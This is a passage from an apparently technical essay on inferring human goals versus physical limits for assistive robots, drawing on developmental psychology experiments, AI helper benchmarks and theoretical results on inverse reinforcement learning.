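Suppose a man uses a remote-controlled robot to bring soup to his mother in bed, and drives it slowly so that it won't frighten her. He takes a different route across the room each time, and the gripper stays closed. DemoSpeedup would probably speed up the crossing because the routes vary, and SAIL might do so because the movement is simple. Both methods look for signs that the robot needs to be precise, but precision isn't why the man drives slowly. A test that counted only successful deliveries wouldn't detect the mistake.

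Operators can also choose to move slowly for reasons that don't apply to the robot's later work. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *SpeedAug*, note that the practical constraints of data collection favour cautious movements that are likely to succeed. An operator who goes slowly to avoid spoiling a recording doesn't want the finished robot to be slow. But if the operator goes slowly because a mistake would break a vase, the robot should take care too.

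Comparing the same person's pace with different equipment can help separate these causes. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) notes that moving a handheld gripper is faster than teleoperation, and that novices often pause where experienced operators don't. If someone speeds up as soon as they switch from a joystick to a handheld gripper, the joystick was probably slowing them down.

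Suppose the man takes 5 seconds to carry an empty tray past the bed by hand, and 10 seconds when his mother is there. With the robot, he takes 20 and 40 seconds. Teleoperation makes him take four times as long in both cases, but he still takes twice as long when his mother is there. An observer should remove the factor of four and keep the factor of two, so the robot should take about 10 seconds when she is there. An observer who attributed all his slowness to the controls might have the robot carry the tray past her in 5 seconds. This assumes that the controls slow every movement by the same factor, which may not hold for delicate steps.

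*EgoSpeedUp* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using videos of people working with their own hands as a guide to the right pace for a robot. Such videos can preserve the deliberate slowness that people show with any equipment. They also reflect the limits of the human body, such as the tendency to slow down for accuracy, which a steadier robot may not need to copy. People can also move faster than the robot's motors can safely manage.

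Some newer systems don't fix the robot's speed until it is in use. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a policy that can run at several speeds and checks its actions at each speed against the robot's motion constraints and the task. With a setting like this, the soup-carrying robot could start at the pace the man showed it and speed up only if his mother asked. If he had been slow only because of the controls, she would wait half a minute longer than necessary for the first delivery.

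## How people tell inability from unwillingness

Reward inference methods often treat what a person can't do as something the person doesn't want to do. Young children are better at telling the two apart. By 18 months, they can work out what an adult was trying to do after seeing only failed attempts. Infants as young as nine months react differently to someone who won't give them a toy and someone who can't.

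### Finishing what someone else failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys built in his laboratory, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Another was a box with a recessed button that set off a buzzer when pressed with a small stick.

Ten children watched an adult complete the intended action with each toy three times. Another ten watched him try and fail three times. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. His face and voice gave no sign of failure. Ten more children saw him handle the toys without attempting anything in particular, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

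| What the children had seen | Trials in which they performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| The act succeeding | 76% |
| Only failed attempts | 80% |
| The adult handling the toy | 20% |
| Nothing | 24% |

Children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the act succeed. They did not take significantly longer or start with trial and error.

Children of this age do copy movements for their own sake. Nine of the ten who saw the adult just handle the toys copied at least one of his arbitrary actions, such as sliding the stick along the box. But when the adult tried and failed to do something, most children did what he seemed to be trying to do, whereas a robot trained by behaviour cloning would have copied his failed attempt.

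In a second experiment, 60 other children saw either a person or a pair of mechanical pincers slip off the dumbbell, with closely matched movements. Of the children who watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the pincers. The path of the movement was therefore not enough to suggest the goal, but the experiment can't show which of the many differences between a person and a machine mattered.

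The pattern of the adult's misses may have helped the children work out his goal. His stick landed on different sides of the button, which made the button a likely target. If he had always missed to the left by the same amount, the children might have thought he was aiming at that spot. Meltzoff didn't test this, but a robot has the same difficulty with a user who tilts the cup the same way in every demonstration.

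Meltzoff also had to allow for what the children could do. One task was to fit a plastic square with a hole in it over a peg. Only half of the children who saw the adult fail managed it, and only 40% of those who saw him succeed did. The recordings showed children in both groups having trouble lining up the hole with the peg. An observer who counted only completed acts would have concluded that many of the children didn't understand what the adult wanted.

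### Won't and can't

The adult in Meltzoff's experiment always appeared to want the result. To test whether an observer can tell inability from unwillingness, an experimenter has to seem unable in some cases and unwilling in others, with the same outcome in both.

In 2004, *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, by Call, Hare and colleagues, tested whether chimpanzees can tell a person who won't give them food from one who can't. A person repeatedly gave a chimpanzee food through a clear panel, then on some trials did not. Sometimes the person was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, the researchers matched each of these actions with similar ones in which the person was unable to give the food. One match for teasing was a clumsy person who dropped the food on the way to the chimpanzee. The food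 moved in a similar way in both cases, and the person looked in the same places.

Without any training, the chimpanzees did more to get the person's attention and left the testing area sooner when the person was unwilling rather than unable. Behne and colleagues (2005) compared how infants responded to adults who were either unwilling or unable to hand over a toy, and found a similar difference from nine months. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, also cite an experiment in which capuchin monkeys made the distinction when a human performed the actions, but not when inanimate rods did.

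Canteloup and Meunier tested 15 Tonkean macaques, a notably tolerant species of monkey. In the unwilling condition, the experimenter moved a raisin back and forth near a feeding hole without letting the monkey take it. In the unable condition, she made the same movements, but a shutter blocked the hole. In a third condition, she offered a pebble and left the raisin on the table. Each trial lasted about 30 seconds.

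| Monkeys' behaviour per trial | Unwilling | Unable | Pebble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent trying to grab the item | 34.8% | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Time spent looking elsewhere | 32.1% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Begging gestures | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Time spent threatening the experimenter | 0.48% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

Most of these differences can be explained without assuming that the monkeys understood what the experimenter wanted. The shutter blocked the monkey as well as the experimenter, so a monkey had less reason to grab at the raisin whatever it thought of her. Threats are harder to explain this way, but they averaged only about a seventh of a second per trial even when she was unwilling. Canteloup and Meunier conclude only that the monkeys may have used her movements and the physical obstacle to predict whether they would get food.

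The macaques also begged less from the unwilling person than from the unable one, whereas the chimpanzees begged more. A difference in behaviour therefore shows that an animal distinguishes the two situations, but not how it interprets them. The clumsy-person condition in the chimpanzee experiment is a better test because dropping the food puts no new barrier in front of the animal.

### The dispute over the head touch

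Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether 14-month-olds consider an adult's constraints when deciding what to copy. The infants watched a woman turn on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. In one condition, she had a blanket around her shoulders and her hands were free. In the other, she pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold the blanket closed. When the infants later had the lamp to themselves, 69% of those who had seen her with free hands touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied.

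Gergely and colleagues argued that the infants had reasoned about her options. If she used her head when her hands were free, doing so must have had some advantage. If her hands were occupied, she had little choice, and the infants could use their own hands instead. On this view, the infants compared her action only with others she could have taken, as a good reward inference method should.

Other researchers reported similar behaviour in 12-month-olds, chimpanzees raised among humans, and dogs. But two rival explanations don't require the infants to think about the adult's options.

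Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation based on the infants' own bodies. Infants who lean forward to touch a lamp with their head put both hands on the table for balance. The woman's hands were on the table only when they were free, so her posture matched the one infants would need only in that condition. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) describes how Paulus and colleagues tested this with three further conditions. Infants often copied the head touch when the woman rested her hands on two balls on the table. They copied it less when she kept her hands under a buttoned blanket, or when she held them in the air, even though she could have used them. In another experiment, the lamp was mounted so that infants could lean forward without support, and the conditions no longer differed.

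Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the infants were distracted. A woman wrapped tightly in a blanket is a strange sight, and an infant staring at the blanket may miss what she does with her head. The researchers tested 58 infants in the two original conditions and two new ones.

| Condition | Infants who copied the head touch |
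|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands occupied | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands occupied, but infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The third condition provides the strongest evidence against the original explanation. The infants had even longer to see that the woman couldn't use her hands, yet they copied her as often as when her hands were free. The result also counts against the posture explanation, since her hands weren't on the table.

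The evidence from the smiley faces is weaker. The 53% did not differ significantly from either original condition. Beisert and colleagues report a significant trend across the three conditions, with the smiley faces in the middle, but the two original conditions already differed significantly from each other, so the trend provides little evidence about distraction.

Beisert and colleagues conclude that their results rule out rational imitation, but that conclusion seems too strong for groups of about 15 infants. While the infants were getting used to the blanket, they also watched the woman kick a ball instead of throwing it, so they may have taken the head touch as part of a game of doing things without hands.

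In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue that the results of Paulus and colleagues have other explanations, though they don't defend either side's conclusions outright. The 2017 study found that infants could remember and copy a new action, but not that they reasoned about why the adult had used it. The head touch is therefore poor evidence that 14-month-olds understand other people's constraints. Meltzoff's results and those with unwilling and unable adults don't depend on the head touch.

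### Inferring rewards and costs together

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues have proposed a general account of how people make these judgements, called the *naive utility calculus*. "Naive" here means that it describes how ordinary people think about one another. In this account, an observer assumes that people choose the action with the greatest utility, which is its reward minus its cost.

People can differ both in what they want and in how hard actions are for them, and an observer uses knowledge of one to infer the other. Suppose a woman takes the mug on the counter instead of the one on the top shelf. If the observer knows that she prefers the top-shelf mug, they can infer that reaching up is hard for her. If they know instead that she can reach it easily, they can infer that she prefers the counter mug.

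In *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues found that 5- and 6-year-olds could use characters' choices to infer differences in ability when they knew what each character liked, and differences in liking when they knew what each could do. The children could also set up informative tests of a character's abilities. For example, putting someone's favourite treat on a high shelf and one they like less on a low shelf helps show whether they can climb. If the treats were swapped, climbers and non-climbers would both take the low one.

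The account also explains why people blame someone less for not helping when helping would have been hard. Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to be kind or indifferent. A kind person values helping at 1, and an indifferent person values it at 0. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, and the person follows the Boltzmann-rational model with beta = 2. The table shows the probability the observer should assign to the person being kind.

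| Cost of helping | If the person refuses | If the person helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 47% | 87% |

As helping takes more effort, a refusal becomes weaker evidence of indifference, and when the effort is high enough, a refusal is no evidence at all. An observer who thinks the effort of helping is 0.1 when it is 2 will judge someone who refuses far too harshly.

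Young children's judgements follow this pattern. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz introduced toddlers to two characters, one of whom was better at operating a toy. When both refused to help, the toddlers still preferred the more competent one but thought the less competent one was nicer. They apparently understood that the competent character could easily have helped but chose not to.

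### What gives inability away

Visible constraints are among the clearest cues. An observer who sees a shutter over a hole, or a person with full hands, can tell which actions are unavailable without knowing the person. But many bodily limits are invisible. Unlike a wheelchair, a stiff shoulder can't be seen by a robot unless the person tries to use it.

Repeated attempts also suggest inability, especially when they miss in different directions, but they don't always show it. In Canteloup and Meunier's experiment, the experimenter moved a raisin towards the monkey five times whether she was unable or unwilling to hand it over. Repetition suggests that someone has a goal, but the goal may be to tease.

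Signs of frustration or surprise can show that a result was unwanted. Canteloup and Meunier describe an experiment in which 14- to 18-month-olds watched an adult perform actions and say either "There!" or "Whoops!" The infants copied more of the actions with "There!" The children in Meltzoff's experiment did well without such signals, so the signals are useful but not essential.

In the coffee cup example, a robot could use the same cue to distinguish a user who wants the cup upright from one who wants to spill exactly three quarters. Suppose people say "whoops" after 60% of unwanted spills and 5% of intended ones. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, one "whoops" makes wanting the cup upright 12 times as likely as wanting the spill. The robot would have to learn these rates for each user, since someone who spills coffee every morning may have stopped saying "whoops".

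People can also use their own bodies as a guide to what other people can do. Someone who has carried a full tray knows why another person is walking slowly with one. This works less well when the bodies differ. An able-bodied adult may not realise how hard it is for someone with arthritis to open a jar. A robot's own body would be an even poorer guide to what a person can do.

### AI models as observers

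Two benchmarks from 2024 put an AI helper in a simulated home with a partner who has physical limits. The helper has to work out the partner's goal and what the partner can't do, and then help.

*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the partner a score from 0 to 1 on each of six abilities: reaching high, lifting weight, opening things, closing them, switching them on and switching them off. The partner tries to make breakfast, make coffee or tidy a room. The helper receives a list of the objects and their positions, along with the partner's last action and whether it succeeded, so it doesn't have to recognise a failed attempt from video.

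Cao and colleagues first trained part of the helper to predict goals and abilities from recordings labelled with the right answers. They then trained it to help, with a reward of 20 for achieving one of the partner's goals and a penalty of 30 if the partner could have managed alone. They included the penalty because they think taking over a task someone can do may hurt that person's self-esteem.

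The finished helper and its partner completed 48% of tasks in rooms not used in training, compared with 35% when the language model GPT-3.5 was the helper and 59% when the helper was a planning program that knew the true goal. In an earlier version trained without the penalty, removing the information about abilities lowered the success rate from 42% to 37%. But it also slightly reduced the average number of steps, so the benefit of modelling abilities was small and uneven.

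Adding the penalty in the last stage of training raised the score for giving only necessary help from 0.46 to 0.50, while the success rate barely changed. The score is hard to interpret because the finished helper's score is higher than its success rate, which should be impossible under the paper's formula. None of the paper's main measures directly tests whether the helper judged the partner's abilities correctly.

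*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder perceptual problem (CHAIC), in which the helper sees only through its own camera. Its partners include a child who can reach up to 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user whose path may be blocked by furniture, and a frail person with a sixth of the usual strength. The limits are gradual, as many real ones are. A partner who attempts something beyond their ability sometimes succeeds, but the probability falls the further the task exceeds that ability.

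The partner has to find certain objects and carry them to a destination. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4. GPT-4o received camera images, while GPT-4 received descriptions from a separate program trained to recognise the partner's actions, including failed attempts to pick things up. They measured how many of the right objects the pair delivered and what share of the objects the helper carried were ones the partner wanted.

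Among helpers without privileged information, GPT-4 had the best delivery rate in six of the eight tasks. But Du and colleagues also measured, in seven tasks, what share of each helper's objects the partner wanted. This share ranged from 25% to 74% for GPT-4, compared with 82% to 91% for a helper that knew the goal. GPT-4's lowest share came from the task where the partner had no physical limit. So at least part of GPT-4's difficulty was in working out goals from what it saw, whether or not the partner had a limit.

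The task with obstacles shows how a helper can score well without addressing the user's limited movement. Working alone, the wheelchair user delivered only 7% of the objects because furniture blocked the way between most rooms. With GPT-4 as the helper, the pair delivered 42%. But both language models often carried objects themselves and left the furniture in place, which would still leave a person unable to move around their own home.

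Help sometimes made the results worse. When the destination was too high for the child, the child alone delivered 28% of the objects, while the child and GPT-4o together delivered 26%. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o often failed to infer its partner's goal, so it followed the partner around and got in the way.

These tests date from May and June 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. A more lasting weakness of the design is that the simulated partners always want to complete the task, so a helper can treat every failure as inability and never be wrong about the reason.

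A test closer to the experiments with infants and chimpanzees would include partners who can do something but don't want to. Two simulated people might leave the same vase on a high shelf, one because they can't reach it and the other because they like it there. A good helper would offer to fetch the vase for the first and leave it alone for the second. It could tell them apart by asking, or by checking whether each person reaches for other things on the same shelf.

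## When goals and bodily limits can be told apart

A man has a blue mug on the top shelf and a white one on the counter, and he takes the white one every morning. He may prefer the blue mug but be unable to reach it, or he may be able to reach it but much prefer the white one. Both explanations fit everything he does. But a robot that can reach the shelf should bring him the blue mug in the first case and the white one in the second.

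Under the Boltzmann-rational model, his choices are weak evidence about whether he can reach the shelf. If he can't reach it, he always takes the white mug. If he can reach it but values the white mug 5 more than the blue one, then with beta = 2 he takes the blue one about once in 22,000 mornings. An observer who starts with even odds and sees him take the white mug every morning for ten years should put the odds that he can't reach the shelf at only 1.18 to 1. A milder preference is easier to rule out; if he valued the white mug only 2 more, a hundred such mornings would bring the same odds to 6 to 1.

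An observer can restate any absolute bodily limit as a dislike in this way. Let C be the trajectories a person can produce, and C′ a larger set that also includes impossible ones. Let r′ equal the person's true reward r for everything in C and minus infinity for everything else. Then for every trajectory ξ in C,

$$\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r'(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C'} \exp(\beta\, r'(\xi'))}$$

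The left side describes someone with a limited body, and the right side describes someone with an unlimited body and an intense dislike. As long as the person's body and surroundings stay the same, no number of demonstrations can show which description is correct.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simpler explanation of behaviour fails for a more general version of this problem. They divide an explanation into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. They had biases and poor reasoning in mind, but a planner could also include a physical limit such as a stiff shoulder.

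If the planner can be anything, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward. For every reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour the observer saw.

Armstrong and Mindermann then measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Three absurd explanations are always among the simplest. Applied to the man with the mugs, they are:

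- He wants nothing, and takes the white mug regardless.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and always succeeds.
- He wants to do the opposite of what he does, and always fails.

Each of these programs needs little more than a description of his behaviour. A program for any other explanation must also generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. If a man pursues some reward competently, an observer can also reverse both the reward and the planner, and conclude that he pursues the opposite reward incompetently. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one and predicts the same behaviour.

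These proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. Even if this conjecture is false, simplicity can favour the true explanation by only a small margin.

More data doesn't help, because the proofs already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

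One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples suggests another source of evidence, the demonstrator's internal workings. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but her call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest.

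### What is different about a body

An observer can measure some of a person's physical limits directly, but can't inspect how the person plans. If a man's fingertips reach 190 cm and the shelf is at 210 cm, he can't reach it unaided, whatever he wants. Other measurements don't fully separate his limits from his wishes. A grip strength test works only if he squeezes as hard as he can, and a shoulder that moves freely may still hurt.

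Bodies also stay much the same from one task to the next. If the man never takes the blue mug but often changes a light bulb at the same height, his reach can't be why he leaves the mug. Tiredness and illness make this inference less reliable, so the observer should compare tasks he does at around the same time.

Physics also restricts the form a limit can take. Someone who can't reach 190 cm can't reach 200 cm from the same position either, whereas a person can dislike any combination of objects. Suppose the man uses everything below 190 cm and none of the ten things above it. One limit on his reach explains why he uses none of the ten. If he instead disliked a random half of his possessions, the chance that he disliked all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

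This evidence counts against a separate dislike of each object, but a general dislike of reaching above 190 cm fits it as well as an inability to do so. The observer can separate those two explanations by measuring the demonstrator's reach. But no measurement of his body can rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which he wants the opposite of what he pursues, so the observer must still assume that he generally tries to get what he wants.

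### Changing the task or the body

Under that assumption, an observer can learn much more by changing the situation. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. The first is that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is optimal, so nobody needs to resolve that ambiguity. The second is that some rewards produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour elsewhere, and an experimenter can separate these by changing the environment.

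In one example, an agent walks through a maze to square x by the shortest route. It may care only about x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. The experimenter can test this by rearranging the walls. If the agent goes through y when it could take another route, it places some value on y. If it stops at y instead of going on to x when x is far away, the experimenter can use the distances to compare the two values.

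Amin and Singh give a procedure that lets an experimenter who can change the environment at will find the whole reward function to any accuracy. The experimenter first uses direct comparisons to find the best and worst outcomes, then offers the agent choices between each remaining outcome and a gamble between those two. Suppose coffee is the best outcome for a woman and having no drink is the worst. If she prefers tea to a 50% chance of coffee, but prefers a 75% chance of coffee to tea, then tea is worth between 0.5 and 0.75 to her, on a scale where no drink is 0 and coffee is 1. Each further choice halves the range, so ten choices in total narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. The procedure assumes that the agent chooses optimally, but people often handle probabilities badly.

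Amin and Singh also simulated a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.97 when the experimenter drew mazes at random, and 0.27 when the experimenter chose each maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to overcome the ambiguity and infer rewards that carry over to new tasks.

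In all this work the observer knows what the agent can do in each environment. With people, the observer can also change what they are able to do. Suppose the man with the mugs gets a step that makes the top shelf easy to reach. If he couldn't reach that shelf before and prefers the blue mug by 0.5, he should now take the blue mug on 73% of mornings. If he instead prefers the white mug by 5, he should still almost never take the blue one. An observer who gives these two explanations even odds at first and sees him take the white mug on the first five mornings should favour a strong preference for it by about 700 to 1. If he takes the blue mug even once, the observer can be almost certain that he doesn't strongly prefer the white one. The observer therefore learns far more from a few mornings with the step than from ten years without it.

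The step may not be a fair test for someone with poor balance. The robot could instead put both mugs on the counter and see which one he takes. This shows which mug he prefers but not whether he could reach the shelf, and the robot needs only his preference to choose a mug for him.

Changing a load works similarly. A woman always puts 0.8 litres of water in a kettle that weighs 1 kg when empty. She may want 0.8 litres, or 1.8 kg may be the most she can lift. If she gets a kettle that weighs 0.5 kg, she should still add 0.8 litres if that is all she wants, but up to 1.3 litres if weight was limiting her. A robot that learned that she wants 0.8 litres would bring her too little water if weight was the actual limit.

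### Inferring limits from known goals

An observer who knows the goal can infer the limits instead, as in constraint inference. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye and colleagues had a helper robot watch a healthy robot and a faulty one carry an object, and the results show that this inference can work well.

For each possible limit, the method calculates how likely both robots' actions would be if the faulty robot had that limit, then updates the limit's probability using Bayes' rule. The helper then replaces the healthy robot and works with the faulty one on a new task, where obstacles block the direct route.

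The researchers used three simulated settings: two agents pushing a rod across a flat surface, two fixed robot arms carrying a beam, and two arms on moving bases. The error in the results table is roughly the proportion of the limits that the method got wrong.

| | Rod | Fixed arms | Moving arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible limits considered | 2,665 | 172 | 475 |
| Error after one demonstration | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.190 |
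| Error after eight demonstrations | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Success on new tasks, knowing nothing about the limits | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Success using the inferred limits | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| Success knowing the true limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |

A robot trained by behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations failed every new task. With two demonstrations of the rod task, the error was 0.003 when the method used both agents' actions and 0.031 when it used only the faulty agent's.

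The conditions favoured the method because the simulated robots chose their actions according to the same behavioural model that the method used to interpret them, and the true limit was always among the candidates. A person's behaviour would fit any model less well. The final tests also covered only three faults in each setting.

Some ambiguity remains even when the goal is known. Ye and colleagues point out that a robot may leave out an action it can perform because the task doesn't need it. They therefore chose demonstration tasks that called for a wide range of movements. Similarly, an observer learns more about how high a man can reach by asking him to touch the highest point he can than by watching him stir his tea, provided that he tries.

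A household robot could learn someone's physical limits this way before trying to infer their unknown goals. Any errors in its model of the person's body would carry over into the inferred goals, so it is important to know how accurate that model has to be.

### How accurate the body model must be

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan address this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They represent the reward by a set of numbers, θ, and measure the error in the observer's model of a person with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence compares the probabilities of the person's actions under the true and assumed models, and is zero when the models agree.

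Their first theorem is a worst-case result that applies to any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any model the observer might assume. However small the error in the model, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its maximum possible value.

To prove this, Hong and colleagues invent a person who is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the demonstrations and otherwise behaves as the model predicts. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, because this quirk would have to match the data exactly.

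Their second theorem gives a guarantee. If θ* is the true reward and θ̃ the inferred one, then on average

$$\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(KL divergence between the true and assumed models)}$$

The guarantee requires the data to identify a single best reward and both models to be *strongly log-concave*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If behaviour responds only weakly to the reward, c is small and the guarantee is weak.

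Bodily limits differ in how well they meet this condition. Effort causes little trouble when a person chooses between two options. The observer learns the difference in value between them minus the difference in effort, so misjudging the difference in effort by 0.2 makes the inferred preference wrong by 0.2.

The condition can hold for motor noise and still give only a weak guarantee. In the earlier message-screen example, the woman's best aim point is proportional to the logarithm of one plus the penalty ratio. If the observer estimates that logarithm, the condition holds with c equal to s²/w², where s is the assumed noise and w is the width of the strip. If the observer assumes noise of 2.5 mm instead of the true 5 mm, c is 1/64, and the theorem allows the estimate of one plus the penalty ratio to be wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The actual error is a factor of 216, which is within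 the guarantee but still far too large for the estimate to be useful.

An absolute limit violates the condition. If the man can't reach the top shelf, he takes the white mug whatever he prefers, so c is zero. A strong dislike nearly violates it. If the observer assumes the man can reach both mugs and considers preferences of up to 0.5 in either direction, the multiplier 2/c is about 2.5. If the observer considers preferences of up to 5, the multiplier is about 11,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for actions that people almost never take, which are also the hardest to interpret.

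The condition can also fail when an action becomes less attractive as the reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example in a small grid, where going up is the best move for low and high values of θ but not for values in between. Walking speed could behave like this. Someone might walk slowly with a drink nobody much wants, hurry with one a guest is waiting for, and walk slowly again with one too precious to spill. An observer who sees them walking slowly can't tell whether the drink matters very little or a great deal.

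Hong and colleagues' experiments gave better results than the worst case. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, gave too little weight to the future or misjudged how a spacecraft would respond. In each case, the reward error was small when the model error was small.

They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They started with an observer that modelled the player as nearly optimal, then changed that model in steps towards the imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model got closer. But these steps led directly towards the true behaviour, whereas a designer who improves one part of a body model may leave another part wrong. The observer also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

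### When a small error has no limit on its effects

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they object to measuring the error in a reward by squared distance, because two rewards with only tiny values can be very close on that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure is zero when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and has a maximum of 1.

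They prove that for a wide class of models, including the Boltzmann model, any mistake in the observer's transition function, which describes what an action will do, can make the inferred reward differ from the true one by at least 0.5 on this measure, however small the mistake. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. A body model is partly a transition function, since it gives the probability that a reach will succeed.

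Suppose an observer believes that a woman succeeds in 90% of her attempts to pick up a glass. The observer considers adding a bonus to her reward, worth M for each success and −9M for each failure. At a 90% success rate, the bonus averages zero, so it doesn't affect the behaviour the observer predicts, however large M is. If she actually succeeds 89% of the time, the bonus averages −0.1M. With M = 100, that is a loss of 10 per attempt, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

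The same example shows a difficulty for a robot with a better body. Even if the observer is right that the woman succeeds 90% of the time, the observer can't tell from her choices whether her reward includes the bonus, because the bonus averages zero at that rate. But a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would gain an average of 0.9M from the bonus on each attempt. With M = 100, it might keep picking up glasses just to collect the bonus. Under a correct Boltzmann model, the inferred reward ranks policies correctly for the demonstrator's own body, but it may rank them wrongly for a different one. Watching her with a glass that is easier or harder to grip would help, because her success rate would change and the bonus would no longer average zero.

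These results hold because the observer considers every possible reward, including very strange ones. Hong and colleagues' guarantee applies to rewards that can be described with a few numbers and identified from the data. Skalse and Abate accept that considering fewer rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must still be among them. A robot that considers only how much someone values an unbroken glass would never infer the bonus, but it also could not learn that someone enjoys the challenge of picking up slippery glasses.

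The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong beta, as Skalse and Abate showed in their earlier paper. If a person really is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows exactly how often they choose each action, a wrong beta only rescales the reward. An error about what the person's body can do is more serious because it can change which outcomes they seem to prefer.

### Learning the model from data

An observer who doesn't trust any particular model of the person could try to learn one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of them also chose their moves with Boltzmann noise.

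The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner. In one version, it first learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In another version, it had no known rewards and began by imitating an optimal planner, assuming that demonstrators are fairly competent. The table shows how well an agent did when it pursued the inferred rewards.

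| How the observer got its planner | Share of the maximum reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started as optimal, then learned with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned with the rewards from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With nothing to favour competent planners, the network found combinations of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour but had almost nothing to do with what the demonstrators wanted. This version was far worse at inferring the goal than the version that started as optimal, yet it predicted more of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids (72% compared with 64%).

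Learning the planner also reduced the reward obtained. For an optimal demonstrator, the network trained on known rewards obtained 86.9% of the maximum reward, while an exact model of optimal planning obtained 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. But the exact model was useful only when its assumptions about the demonstrator were roughly right. It obtained 8.7% when the demonstrator planned well but chose its moves with Boltzmann noise.

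They recommend a middle course between learning everything from data and relying on fixed assumptions. Their method assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and they call this a strong assumption because a person's biases may differ between tasks. The assumption is more plausible for reach or strength. A robot could therefore use an exact model of how arms move and estimate only a few numbers for each person, such as how high they can reach and how much their hand shakes. This could take far fewer than 7,000 demonstrations, though the robot would still misread anyone whose limits didn't fit the model.

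## Reward inference with a model of the body

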